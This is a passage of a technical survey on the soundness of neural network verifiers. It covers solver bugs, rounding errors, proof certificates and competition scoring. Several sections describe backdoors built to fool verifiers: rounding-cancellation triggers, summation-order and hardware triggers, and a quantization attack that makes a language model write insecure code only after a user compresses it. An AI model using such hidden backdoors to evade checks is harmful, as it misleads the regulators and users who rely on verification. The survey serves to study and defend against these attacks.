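Robert Brummayer and Armin Biere brought fuzzing to SMT solvers in 2009. Barrett (2009) announced their tools to other developers in *New SMT debugging tools available*, writing that they had found "an impressive number of bugs" and that many developers had vowed never to release a new version without running the tools first.

Eleven years later, Winterer and colleagues reported 57 bugs in Z3 and CVC4 over four months, and the developers confirmed 45. Of these, 29 were soundness bugs, 24 in Z3 and 5 in CVC4. By September 2022, the Yin-Yang project (2022), which grew out of this work, listed 386 soundness bugs in Z3 and 77 in CVC4 and cvc5. Of those, 130 of the Z3 bugs and 9 of the CVC4 and cvc5 bugs were still open.

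The newest campaigns use language models to help produce test formulas, but not to judge the solvers' answers. Asking a model to write each formula is slow, and about half of the formulas are invalid. Sun and colleagues instead had GPT-4 read the solvers' documentation and write small programs that generate pieces of formulas. Their fuzzer inserts these pieces into existing formulas, with no further calls to the model. It led to 45 bug reports for Z3 and cvc5, of which 35 were for crashes, 6 for solutions that did not satisfy the formula, and 4 for soundness bugs. Three of the Z3 bugs had been in the solver for more than six years. Maltsis and Winterer had a model label each expression in existing test files with its type, so that their fuzzer could swap expressions without mixing up types. Labelling 54,720 files in 21 languages cost an estimated $215. A six-month campaign led to 20 bug reports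 for Z3 and 20 for cvc5.

*CAST Continuous Fuzzing for SMT Solvers* (Zhukov, 2026) reruns a fuzzer whenever developers change the solver's code, and its abstract doesn't mention using a language model. In 90 days it found 42 bugs in Z3 and cvc5, 12 of them soundness bugs. In January 2026, Z3's developers added *Soundness Bug Detector & Reproducer* (2026), instructions for an AI agent that tries to reproduce reports of wrong answers. Leonardo de Moura, one of Z3's original authors, said the same year that users still find wrong results in it.

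These counts don't measure how often solvers give wrong answers. Sun and colleagues ran about ten million formulas, but they built them from older formulas that had already triggered bugs, and most of the bugs they found were only in development versions. Winterer and colleagues call soundness bugs in Z3 and CVC4 rare. Many of the bugs involve strings, sets or non-linear arithmetic, while checking the robustness of a ReLU network needs only linear arithmetic and case splits. An attacker who supplies such a network can choose its numbers but cannot make the solver apply a faulty rule about strings.

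Some researchers doubt that the bugs matter much in practice. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a researcher who fuzzes verification tools admits to being "not fully sold" on the dangers. A bug can sit in a solver for years without affecting anyone's result, but ordinary use does trigger some. Winterer and colleagues report that before 2020, almost all critical bugs in Z3 and CVC4 were found through the applications that used them. The sceptical researcher's own work also found soundness bugs in commercial equivalence checkers, which chip designers rely on to approve hardware designs.

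### Tolerances in mixed-integer solvers

Mixed-integer solvers mostly calculate in floating-point arithmetic, where a variable that should equal 0 may come out as 0.0000000001. They therefore accept values that are close enough. By default, Gurobi treats any value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole.

This can go badly wrong when a formula contains large constants. Suppose $z$ must be 0 or 1 and

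$$x\le 1{,}000{,}000\,z.$$

$x$ is not meant to be positive when $z=0$. But the solver accepts $z=0.00001$ as 0, which lets $x$ be as large as 10.

Verifiers use constraints of this form to describe ReLUs. If a neuron's input $v$ lies between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000, its output $x$ must satisfy

$$x\ge 0,\quad x\ge v,\quad x\le 1{,}000{,}000\,z,\quad x\le v+1{,}000{,}000\,(1-z).$$

With $z=0$, these force $x=0$, and with $z=1$ they force $x=v$. Now let $v=-3$ and $z=0.00001$. The third condition allows $x$ up to 10, and the fourth allows far more. A neuron that should output 0 can therefore output 10 in the solver's solution, and the solver may return an image that the real network classifies correctly.

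This is a false alarm. The tolerance only adds solutions, so if the solver correctly finds that the relaxed problem has none, the original has none either. The verifier can catch the false alarm by running the network on the image. It must then return "unknown" or try again with smaller constants. With tight bounds of ±1,000 on $v$, for example, the same tolerance lets $x$ reach only 0.01. The verifier must not discard the image and treat the case as verified, because a real counterexample may remain.

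### When rounding discards a branch

The dangerous errors happen when the solver wrongly discards part of the search. In each branch, a mixed-integer solver temporarily drops the whole-number requirement and minimises the margin over the resulting larger set of solutions. This *linear relaxation* is much easier to solve, and its minimum is never above the true minimum in that branch. If it is positive, the branch contains no counterexample and the solver can discard it. But if the relaxation's exact minimum is −0.0000001 and rounding turns it into +0.0000001, the solver discards a branch that may contain the only counterexample.

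The same can happen in *presolve*, where the solver simplifies the problem before searching. Suppose $x$ is a whole number, $x\le 100+a+b+c$, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each at most 0.4. Then $x\le 101.2$, so $x$ can be at most 101. A program that rounds to the nearest three significant digits would round $100+0.4=100.4$ to 100, do the same after each of the other two additions, and derive $x\le 100$. If every counterexample has $x=101$, the solver has removed them all and will report "infeasible" even if every later step is exact.

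*Cuts* carry the same risk. A cut is an extra inequality that rules out fractional solutions while keeping all the whole-number ones. The solver derives cuts by combining and rounding existing constraints, and an error in one coefficient can make a cut remove a valid solution.

Solvers leave small safety margins when they make these decisions, and on well-behaved problems the margins usually absorb the rounding errors, but nobody has proved that they always do. If a branch is lost, the user has no image to test, whereas a false alarm caused by a tolerance comes with one.

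### Safe bounds and exact solving

A solver does not have to compute the minimum of a linear relaxation exactly to get a valid lower bound. Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina showed how to make the bound safe in *Safe Bounds in Linear and Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2004). Suppose the problem is to minimise $c^Tx$ subject to $Ax\ge b$, where each variable $x_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$. Take any list $y$ of non-negative weights, one for each inequality, and let $r=c-A^Ty$. Then every permitted $x$ satisfies

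$$c^Tx=y^TAx+r^Tx\ \ge\ y^Tb+\sum_j\min(r_jl_j,\ r_ju_j).$$

The first part holds because $Ax\ge b$ and the weights are non-negative. The second replaces each term $r_jx_j$ with its smallest possible value. Any non-negative weights give a valid bound, although how tight it is depends on the weights. The solver can therefore find $y$ with fast, inexact arithmetic, and only the final expression needs outward rounding.

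For example, minimise $x$ subject to $3x\ge 1$ and $0\le x\le 10$. The true minimum and the ideal weight are both 1/3. Suppose the solver returns a weight of 0.334. Without a correction, it would report a lower bound of 0.334, which is too high. Here $r=1-3\times0.334=-0.002$, and the smallest value of $-0.002x$ is −0.02, so the safe bound is $0.334-0.02=0.314$.

Wide variable ranges weaken the safe bound, and the bound is useless if a variable with non-zero $r_j$ has no limit in the relevant direction. This rarely matters for neural networks, because a bounded set of images gives every neuron a bounded range. The method can also confirm that a branch is infeasible. With $c=0$, the quantity to minimise is always 0, so a positive safe bound means the branch has no solution.

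Safe bounds protect the decision to discard a branch, but not the earlier presolve steps and cuts. The exact version of SCIP, an academic mixed-integer solver, protects those too. William Cook, Thorsten Koch, Daniel Steffy and Kati Wolter published a hybrid version in 2013 that mostly uses floating-point arithmetic with safe bounds and switches to exact fractions when the bounds are not good enough. Leon Eifler and Ambros Gleixner later added exact presolve and a faster exact solver for the linear problems. On a standard benchmark collection, their version was on average 10.7 times as fast as the 2013 version and solved 2.9 times as many problems within two hours. It is still much slower than ordinary solvers on many problems.

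### Certificates for "unsatisfiable"

Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors but not programming errors. A certificate protects against both, because the checker rejects a bad argument whatever caused it.

SAT solvers have the most mature certificates. The usual format, DRAT, is a log of the clauses that the solver adds and deletes, where a clause is a list of conditions joined by "or". Take four clauses:

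$$a\lor b,\qquad a\lor\neg b,\qquad \neg a\lor b,\qquad \neg a\lor\neg b.$$

The certificate first adds the clause $a$. The checker tests this clause by assuming $a$ is false. The first clause then forces $b$ to be true and the second forces it to be false, which is a contradiction, so $a$ must be true. The third clause now forces $b$ to be true and the fourth forces it to be false. The checker has reached a contradiction without any assumption, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

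DRAT also allows clauses that do not follow from the formula, as long as adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. This lets solvers record simplifications that introduce new variables or remove some solutions while keeping at least one.

A DRAT checker has to search for the clauses that justify each step. LRAT lists them explicitly, so its checker can be simpler and faster. Typically, an unverified program converts DRAT to LRAT, and cake_lpr, a checker by Yong Kiam Tan, Marijn Heule and Magnus Myreen, checks the result. If the conversion goes wrong, cake_lpr rejects the certificate. The developers of cake_lpr proved it correct down to the machine code, so its compiler does not have to be trusted separately. Neither the SAT solver nor the converter is then in the trusted computing base.

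Certificates can be enormous. In 2018, Heule used a SAT solver to settle a century-old question in number theory. The certificate was two petabytes, and a formally verified checker confirmed it. Checking can also take longer than solving. The SAT Competition has allowed solvers 5,000 seconds per problem and checkers 40,000 seconds.

An SMT certificate also has to justify the reasoning in each theory. For linear arithmetic, a list of multipliers is enough. If $x\ge 2$, $y\ge 1$ and $x+y\le 2$, adding the first two conditions gives $x+y\ge 3$, which contradicts the third. Other theories need many more rules, and so do the rewriting steps, where bugs tend to occur. Solvers do not all use the same format. The Alethe format has an independent checker, Carcara, while cvc5 can also write certificates in its own format. Some certificates contain steps that assert a conclusion without justifying it,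 and a user has to make sure that the checker rejects or at least reports them.

VIPR is a certificate format for mixed-integer problems. Its checker uses exact fractions and accepts a few kinds of step: combining inequalities, rounding a bound on a whole-number expression, and splitting into cases. Rounding can show, for instance, that no whole number $x$ satisfies both $2x\ge 1$ and $2x\le 1$. Dividing by 2 gives $x\ge 1/2$ and $x\le 1/2$, and rounding then gives $x\ge 1$ and $x\le 0$, a contradiction. Exact SCIP can produce certificates in this format.

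VeriPB handles linear constraints on 0/1 variables. Like DRAT, it permits steps that remove some solutions but keep at least one, which many presolve techniques need. It also has a formally verified checker. But neurons in an ordinary ReLU network take continuous values, so VeriPB certificates suit networks whose weights and activations take only a few discrete values.

All of these certificates refer to the formula that the solver received. If the verifier dropped a minus sign while translating the network, cake_lpr would correctly accept a proof about a different network. Rounding a weight in the solver's input file also changes the network. The single-precision number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, so if the verifier writes it as "0.1", even an exact solver will analyze a slightly different network. To remove the translation from the trusted computing base, a checker would have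 to rebuild the formula from the network file, or someone would have to prove the translator correct.

Certificate coverage is also uneven. Solvers often support new theories before they can produce complete certificates for them, and 11 of the bugs Sun and colleagues found were in new or solver-specific theories. Gurobi, which MIPVerify and some runs of α,β-CROWN rely on, does not output a certificate for its branch-and-bound search. Its users must either trust an "infeasible" result or solve the problem again with a tool that produces a certificate.

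## Neural networks built to deceive a verifier

Suppose a regulator accepts only image classifiers that a verifier has proved robust. A supplier whose network fails can retrain it, or look for an unsafe version that the verifier accepts. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) had this kind of certification in mind in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. The supplier designs the network, can usually run the same verifier privately as often as it likes, and may also write the software that runs the network after approval.

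More familiar attacks don't depend on an error in the verifier. An ordinary adversarial input exploits a weakness in an honestly trained network, and a sound verifier would not certify the network around that image. An ordinary *backdoor* is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular pattern in the input. Tests miss it because the test images don't contain the pattern, but if adding the pattern changes the image by less than ε, a sound verifier will not report "proved". A supplier who wants a certificate therefore needs a backdoor whose effect disappears in the verifier's own calculations.

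### A backdoor inside a rounding error

The network that Jia and Rinard built to deceive CROWN relied on rounding errors that occur when the network runs. Zombori and colleagues instead built a network that runs as designed but causes arithmetic errors in the verifier.

They started with an MNIST classifier that other researchers had trained to be robust, and chose as the trigger a top left pixel $p$ brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. In MNIST this pixel is always 0. Three added neurons detect the trigger:

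$$A=\max(0,\,1-20p),\qquad B=\max(0,\,1-2A),\qquad C=\max(0,\,10^{17}B-10^{17}+1).$$

For a normal image, $A=1$ and $B=0$, so the input to $C$ is very negative and $C=0$. Once $p$ reaches 0.05, $A=0$ and $B=1$, so the two large terms cancel and $C=1$.

As with $2^{24}+1$ in single precision, the order of the additions matters. In double precision $10^{17}+1$ rounds to $10^{17}$, so a program that adds the 1 before subtracting $10^{17}$ gets 0 instead of 1. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last and gets the right answer. MIPVerify leaves the order to its mixed-integer solver, which rearranges the problem in ways that users can't easily control. If the solver rounds away the 1, $C$ appears to be 0 for every image, and the backdoor appears never to switch on.

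The rest of the network keeps two copies of the ten class scores, one shifted by one place, and $C$ determines which copy reaches the output. With the trigger present, the network classifies a 3 as a 4 and a 9 as a 0. Zombori and colleagues chose this behaviour arbitrarily, and a supplier could substitute any other.

MIPVerify, run with Gurobi, checked the modified network on the MNIST test set, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1. It reported adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images, the same figure as for the original network. The correct figure was 100%, because brightening one pixel is enough to change the network's answer for any image.

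Other solvers produced the same error as Gurobi. On a smaller network with a single input, Zombori and colleagues tried 500 settings of one weight with 17 sizes of the large weight, from $2^{54}$ to $2^{70}$. MIPVerify gave a false proof every time, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or the open-source GLPK.

A weight of $10^{17}$ would look suspicious to anyone who inspected the network, so Zombori and colleagues spread it over 20 or 50 extra layers, where only the product of the weights is large. With 50 layers, weights averaging about 2.1 multiply to $2^{54}$. With a product of that size, the disguised networks fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers in more than 92% of cases, and with larger products they always did.

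Outward rounding would prevent this particular false proof. It would bound $10^{17}+1$ between $10^{17}$ and the next double-precision number, $10^{17}+16$, and after the subtraction the verifier would know only that $C$ lies between 0 and 16. It could no longer rule out the backdoor. The results for other verifiers roughly fit this explanation:

| Verifier | Small network | MNIST network with backdoor |
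|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | Not fooled | Could not process it |
| Neurify | Fooled | False proofs for all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | Fooled after a small change to the network | False proofs for 180 of 980 images |
| RefinePoly | Not tested | False proofs for 33 of 980 images |

ReluVal rounds its intervals outward, but only by a fixed amount, and Zombori and colleagues suspect that an attack designed for it would work. RefinePoly combines DeepPoly, which accounts for rounding, with a mixed-integer solver, which generally does not. Neurify's bounds included infinite and undefined values, so it may have failed because of an unrelated bug. Zombori and colleagues call all these tests preliminary.

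An ordinary search for adversarial images is a useful second check, but it can miss a backdoor. Two standard attacks exposed the single-pixel backdoor, one on more than 30% of images and the other on more than 90%. When the trigger was instead a pattern of dark and bright pixels in a 3 × 3 corner of the image, neither attack did better than it had on the original network.

### Adding noise to the weights

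Zombori and colleagues propose a defence that takes little computation. Before verification, someone other than the supplier changes every weight by a random amount, at most one part in a billion. This barely affects ordinary networks. The MNIST classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, and MIPVerify's verdict on the version without the backdoor did not change for any test image.

The backdoor depends on two huge weights cancelling exactly. Noise makes them differ by millions, which is far larger than the 1. In about half of the noisy copies the difference is negative, so $C$ is always 0 and the backdoor stays off. In the other half the difference is positive and the backdoor still works, but $C$ is now too large to be lost to rounding. Among noisy copies of the small network that still behaved as designed, verification with Gurobi revealed the true behaviour every time. For a noisy MNIST network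 with a working backdoor, it did so on 98.3% of test images. When the noise was increased to changes of up to one part in a thousand, the figure fell to 75.85%.

If the noise switches the backdoor off, the verifier will correctly find nothing wrong with the noisy copy, but the supplier's original network will still contain the backdoor. The regulator should repeat the test with fresh noise, or certify the noisy copy and require the supplier to deploy it.

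Zombori and colleagues did not test the defence against a supplier who expects it. They claim only that it stops "our particular attack", and they conjecture that other numerical attacks exist. The noise makes any trick that needs exact cancellation harder, but a supplier who knows the method can add similar noise in private and redesign the network until most noisy copies pass. A supplier who may resubmit after a failure doesn't need most copies to pass. The noise also doesn't help when the verifier's mistake is unrelated to rounding.

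### Planted counterexamples

In 2023, Marabou reported every property in VNN-COMP's vision transformer benchmark as proved, and no competitor could refute any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

Zhou and colleagues built counterexamples into the networks in SoundnessBench, so the benchmark does not depend on competitors to find them. For each network, they generated 20 random inputs and assigned each input to one of two classes. For ten of these inputs, they also picked a second point near a corner of the permitted region, which the network was meant to misclassify. They then trained the network towards two conflicting goals.

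The first goal was to misclassify the planted points by a small margin. Training stopped rewarding a higher score for the wrong class once it exceeded the correct class's score by 0.01, because a larger margin made the points easier for attacks to find. The second goal was to classify everything else near the 20 inputs correctly. At each training step, an attack searched for misclassified points and the network learned to correct them. This tended to undo earlier corrections, so Zhou and colleagues also trained the network on the points from the 300 most recent rounds.

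Finally, they ran much stronger attacks, with up to 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every case in which an attack succeeded. This left 206 cases with hidden counterexamples, spread over 26 networks, and a verifier that answers "proved" for any of them is wrong. In the two networks where they measured the distance, a planted counterexample was typically less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point, while the permitted regions extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

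Three of the verifiers Zhou and colleagues tested made this mistake. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave ten false proofs in one search mode and fewer in the other, all on two networks with an average-pooling layer. Such a layer slides a small window across the image and outputs the average of the values inside it. Both tools rely on the auto_LiRPA library, which treated the window as always moving by its own width. On networks where it didn't, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the bug after the researchers sent them the test cases.

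The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, 10 on a network with a smooth activation function and 19 on two small vision transformers. Its developers suspect the errors come from its interaction with part of Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither could process the transformers.

If SoundnessBench finds no bugs in a verifier, that is only modest evidence that the verifier is sound. The benchmark's networks take between 10 and 75 numbers as input, far fewer than a photograph contains, and the verifiers often returned "unknown", which can't expose a soundness bug.

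Zhou and colleagues were looking for accidental bugs and did not design a network to exploit any of them. A dishonest supplier who noticed the pooling bug before the fix could have built a network with an affected layer and trained it to give a harmful response that attacks would fail to trigger. The weights could all have been of ordinary size, and adding noise to them would not have corrected the library's assumption.

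### Disagreement between competing tools

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,135 incorrect results from verifiers in the main track. Of these, 955 came from Agate, an unfinished tool that produced no valid counterexamples. The other 12 tools gave 180 incorrect answers and about 24,000 that the organisers accepted, an error rate of roughly 0.7%. NeuralSAT had 94 errors, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN 1. These figures include violations that a tool claimed without a valid counterexample as well as false proofs, and they omit any false proof that nobody refuted.

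Even the number of known errors depends on how the organisers check counterexamples. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another because of rounding. They therefore scored the competition twice, counting 62 incorrect results when they required an exact violation and 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. All 433 additional errors were "proved" answers. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, produced 382 of them, but the other 51 came from CORA, NNV, NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

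Some of those proofs may be correct. If the smallest margin is half a millionth, a proof that it is positive is correct, yet an input with that margin counts as a violation under the tolerance. To deal with this, the 2026 rules require each counterexample to be run in a fixed software environment. If it violates the property exactly, tools that answered "proved" lose 150 points. If it only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found it still gets its points, but no other tool loses any. This protects correct proofs of narrow margins, but also some false ones.

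The penalty for incorrect answers is also weaker than it looks, because a benchmark score can't fall below zero. On one 2026 benchmark, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 incorrect ones, for a total of −3,270 points. The organisers counted this as 0 out of 100, and NeuralSAT still finished fourth overall. A team that expects its tool to solve nothing on a benchmark therefore loses no points by having it guess.

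In 2026 the vision transformer benchmark again produced a result that nobody could check. A tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no tool refuted any. ACT received full marks, which cut α,β-CROWN's score on the benchmark to 61.5. ACT may be right, but there is reason for doubt because it proved only 35 properties on an image benchmark where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and it gave 10 incorrect answers elsewhere. Marabou's perfect score on the vision transformer benchmark in 2023 had looked similar.

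Confirming ACT's answers with a second tool would help, but how much depends on what the two tools share. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on false proofs because they used the same library. Both can also call Gurobi, as can ACT. Separate code is not always enough, since Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK all lost the same 1 to rounding in the network that Zombori and colleagues built. A supplier can also run every verifier that a regulator is known to use and submit only a network that passes them all.

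SoundnessBench, one of the 2026 benchmarks, had 60 cases. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples in 45 of them, and Vibecheck, the overall runner-up, found them in 39. Verifiers had found very few in the original tests. As search methods improve, planted counterexamples become easier to find, and testers have to train new networks.

A tester can detect some bugs without a counterexample by running the network on random permitted inputs and checking whether each neuron's value lies within the verifier's bounds. A value well outside them shows that the bounds are wrong, even if the network classifies that input correctly. ACT's developers say that it includes such a check. Like any random test, it offers little protection against a supplier who targets a rare bug. The competition's organisers eventually want to require a certificate with every "proved" answer, which would be a stronger remedy.

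## When the deployed network is not the verified network

Even a verifier with no bugs proves a statement about a function on the real numbers, and the deployed program only approximates that function, often after the original file has been compressed, converted and compiled. In *Neural Network Verification Is a Programming Language Challenge*, Lucas Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) call this difference between the verified function and the deployed program the *implementation gap*.

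Szász and colleagues address the gap by defining two separate verification problems. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $D$ the set of images within ε of the original, and $f$ the list of margins between the original class and each other class. The theoretical problem is the usual robustness claim over the real numbers, that $f(x;\theta)\ge 0$ for every $x\in D$.

Now let $\mathcal{E}$ be a deployment environment. Its number format can represent only some inputs, which form a set $X$. Let $r(x;\theta,\mathcal{E})$ be the set of all outputs that the network could give for $x$ in that environment. It is a set because the order of additions may change from run to run. The practical problem is to prove

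$$\text{for every } x\in D\cap X \text{ and every } z\in r(x;\theta,\mathcal{E}):\quad z\ge 0.$$

Proving a network robust in real arithmetic does not prove that it is robust in the floating-point arithmetic used in deployment, or vice versa. Rounding can turn a tiny positive margin negative, as Jia and Rinard showed by attacking MIPVerify. It can also turn a slightly negative margin into exactly zero, which counts as robust here, so the deployed network can be robust even if the network in real arithmetic is not.

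### Why bounds for one order can miss another

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, use a toy format that keeps one significant digit, so 11 becomes 10. In this format

$$(7+4)-5=10-5=5,\qquad 7+(4-5)=7-1=6.$$

Suppose a verifier rounds outward but follows the second order. Both steps are exact, so it returns an interval that contains only 6. A machine that uses the first order gets 5, which lies outside the interval. Outward rounding accounts only for rounding errors in the order the verifier follows, and the second order has none. If the verifier follows the first order instead, it bounds 11 between 10 and 20, subtracts 5 from both ends, and rounds the upper end from 15 up to 20. The resulting interval, from 5 to 20, contains both answers.

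Szász and colleagues prove the general version. Outward rounding along any order of addition gives an interval that contains both the real result and the rounded result for that order. A verifier is therefore safe if the deployed network always adds in one known order and the verifier follows it in the same number format. If the order can vary, the lower bound is still safe if the verifier follows an order that produces the smallest possible result, and the upper bound is safe if it follows one that produces the largest. But if the environment allows every order, there are always sums for which the interval computed along one order misses the result of another. The extra error terms in DeepZ do not change this.

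Adding the largest numbers first does not always give the smallest result. In double precision, numbers just above $2^{53}$ are 2 apart, so if we start with $2^{53}$ and add 1.25 three times, each 1.25 rounds up to 2 and the total is $2^{53}+6$. If we add the three copies of 1.25 together first, we get 3.75, and the total rounds to $2^{53}+4$. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest result is NP-hard in general. They have not proved it, but other researchers have proved that a very similar problem is NP-hard.

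### Backdoors triggered by the environment

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues took the MNIST classifier that Zombori and colleagues had used and added a neuron that sums a fixed list of numbers. The sum depends on the environment the network runs in, not on the image. When the sum equals the trigger value, the network shifts every class score to the next class, and its accuracy drops from 98.11% to 0.11%.

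One pair of networks responds to floating-point precision, using the sum $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$. The other three respond to the order of additions. Here ω is the smallest positive number that adding 1 leaves unchanged, which is $2^{24}$ in single precision and $2^{53}$ in double.

- *Order1* repeats one pattern 15 times: add ω/4 four times, add 1, subtract ω/4 four times. From left to right every 1 disappears and the total is 0. The real total is 15.
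- *Order2* adds 1/256 a total of 512 times, then adds ω and subtracts it. From left to right the total is 2, but if ω comes early, the small numbers disappear and the total is 0.
- *Order3* does the same with 512 ones. The total is 512 from left to right, and 0 only if ω is among the first two numbers.

Szász and colleagues ran the Order networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and single images or batches of ten. They then ran ten verifier set-ups on all the networks.

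| Network | Environments that triggered the backdoor | Set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Every test at the trigger precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Verifier set-ups that missed a backdoor reported 94 to 97 of the first 100 test images as robust, about as many as for the original network, when the correct number was 0. MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and all three versions of β-CROWN missed the Order2 backdoor. The four methods in ERAN detected it, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck.

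Batch size alone could change how a network behaved. In PyTorch on a GPU, Order1 misclassified nearly every image when it processed them one at a time, but worked normally on batches of ten.

Some of the verdicts counted as failures are correct by the verifiers' own standard. Order2 and Order3 behave normally over the real numbers, so "robust" is true of the function that the verifiers set out to analyse. Order1 is malicious over the real numbers, and every set-up caught it. The evidence from Order3 is also weaker than it appears in the table, because no tested environment triggered it. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order a complex environment might use, so a verifier must account for all of them.

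Accounting for every summation order may take less computation than the NP-hardness conjecture implies, because a verifier needs only a lower bound on the minimum, not its exact value. The error bound that Murray uses for sums is a single formula that holds for any order. For Order3 in double precision, it allows an error of roughly 1,000 on either side of the exact total of 512. That interval includes 0, so a verifier using the bound could not have returned "proved". The bound covers only reordering. The Winograd algorithm, for example, transforms the inputs and filters before multiplying them, so it needs its own error analysis.

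Szász and colleagues concede that the huge weights in their networks are easy to spot. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that doesn't use such weights. They trained an ordinary image classifier until its decision boundary passed very close to one chosen image. Then they made 256 variants, half by reordering neurons and half by flipping five bits in the weights, and looked for one that classified the image differently on two graphics processors. Within six rounds, the attack worked in at least 94% of attempts for almost every pair of Nvidia processors they tried, and the altered networks typically kept 99.8% of their accuracy.

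This attack threatens acceptance tests more than robustness proofs. The chosen image must lie almost exactly on the decision boundary, so a sound verifier would not certify the network around it at any useful ε.

### Does the gap matter without an attacker?

Order3 networks are built deliberately, so practical soundness arguably matters only when the supplier is dishonest. Measurements on ordinary image classifiers partly support this. Schlögl and colleagues ran the same networks on the same inputs on 75 platforms and got up to 26 different outputs, but the predicted class rarely changed. In one example from their conference slides, a network labels an image "Shirt" on two Intel processors, with a confidence of 0.50000011, and "Coat" on an AMD processor, with 0.49999996. A verifier could not certify an image so close to a tie for any useful ε.

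The same measurements show that the deployment environment would be hard to specify precisely. On CPUs, each platform produced exactly the same output on every run. On GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs, mainly because the software times several convolution algorithms once each before processing the first image and then uses the fastest. A small delay elsewhere in the machine can change which algorithm it selects. On one GPU, the software selected six different sequences of algorithms in 33 runs and produced four different outputs.

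Someone other than the supplier can also be the attacker. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, ran large matrix multiplications in a separate process on the same graphics processor as a classifier. The extra work changed the order in which the classifier's additions finished. For inputs close enough to the decision boundary, they could push a simple linear classifier towards a chosen answer at least 82.7% of the time by tuning the size of the matrices. A cloud customer who shares a processor with strangers could experience the same effect by chance.

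They also tested networks that classify the nodes of a graph, which rely heavily on additions in no fixed order. On one such network, the extra work cut the average number of correct answers from 405 to 403 out of 500. For inputs that an ordinary adversarial attack had already altered, the largest drop was from 316 to 303. Results varied by around 10 to 20 nodes between trained copies of the network, so the smaller drop means little. Repeated testing is a poor substitute for a bound, because 1,000 runs of the linear classifier covered less than a third of the range of results that other orders could produce.

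Language models are more exposed because they produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and feed each token back in as input. *Greedy* decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, so it adds no deliberate randomness. Even so, Yuan and colleagues found that greedy results change materially with the batch size, the number and type of graphics processors, and the numerical precision, as *The Integer Alibi* (2026) reports. Servers group requests from different users into batches, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

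In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, one model received the same question about the 1966 World Cup on three inference systems. The scores differed on all three, and the top token changed on one. Such differences can change an image classifier's answer only once per image, but they can change any token in a long text, and each changed token alters the input for everything that follows. Neural network verifiers cannot yet handle models of this size, so for now the problem mostly affects testing. A safety test run on a laboratory's own machines examines a slightly different system from the one users reach.

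### Quantization after verification

*Quantization* stores weights, and often the values that pass between layers, in fewer bits, commonly as 8-bit or 4-bit integers with a shared scale factor. It makes networks smaller and faster, and people often do it after all other work on the network is done. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) describes the result as a new interpretation of the same layers, since the same weights can define one function over the real numbers, another in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, and a third in 8-bit fixed-point arithmetic. A proof about one of these functions does not carry over to the others.

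Rounding weights to 8 bits can change a neuron's weighted sum much more than single-precision rounding can. If the 8-bit weights cover the range from −1 to 1, they lie about 0.0078 apart, and rounding moves each weight by up to 0.0039. For a neuron with 784 inputs between 0 and 1, the sum can change by up to about 3, compared with about 0.04 for single-precision rounding.

One way to reuse the original proof is to bound how much the two networks' scores differ. If quantization moves every score by at most δ, it moves each margin by at most 2δ, so proving that the original margin exceeds 2δ ensures that the quantized margin stays positive. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) defines such a bound over a set of inputs, and *QEBVerif* (2022) is a tool for verifying one. Murray notes that methods for comparing a network with its compressed version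 assume real arithmetic for both, so rounding must still be accounted for separately.

A dishonest supplier can exploit the gap with weights of ordinary size. Suppose the quantizer rounds to the nearest tenth. It turns every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 into 0.3, so the supplier can move the original weight anywhere in that range without changing the quantized network. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues used this in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They first trained a language model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code, and calculated the range in which each weight would quantize to the same value. Then they retrained the model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its range. The published full-precision model passes inspection, but the bad behaviour returns when a user quantizes it with standard software. In 2025 they extended the attack to GGUF, a popular format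 for running language models on personal computers, which uses more complicated rounding that the first attack could not handle.

Even a perfect verifier would not help here if it examined the full-precision model, because its proof would be about a model that the user never runs.

### Conversion, compilation and preprocessing

Developers often move a network trained in one framework to another through an exchange format such as ONNX. A *deep learning compiler* may then merge layers, rearrange calculations and generate code for a particular chip. Each step can introduce errors unrelated to rounding. When researchers ran three well-known image classifiers in different frameworks, up to 72% of the predicted labels changed. A 2021 study by Qingchao Shen and colleagues collected 603 bugs from three compilers (TVM, Glow and nGraph).

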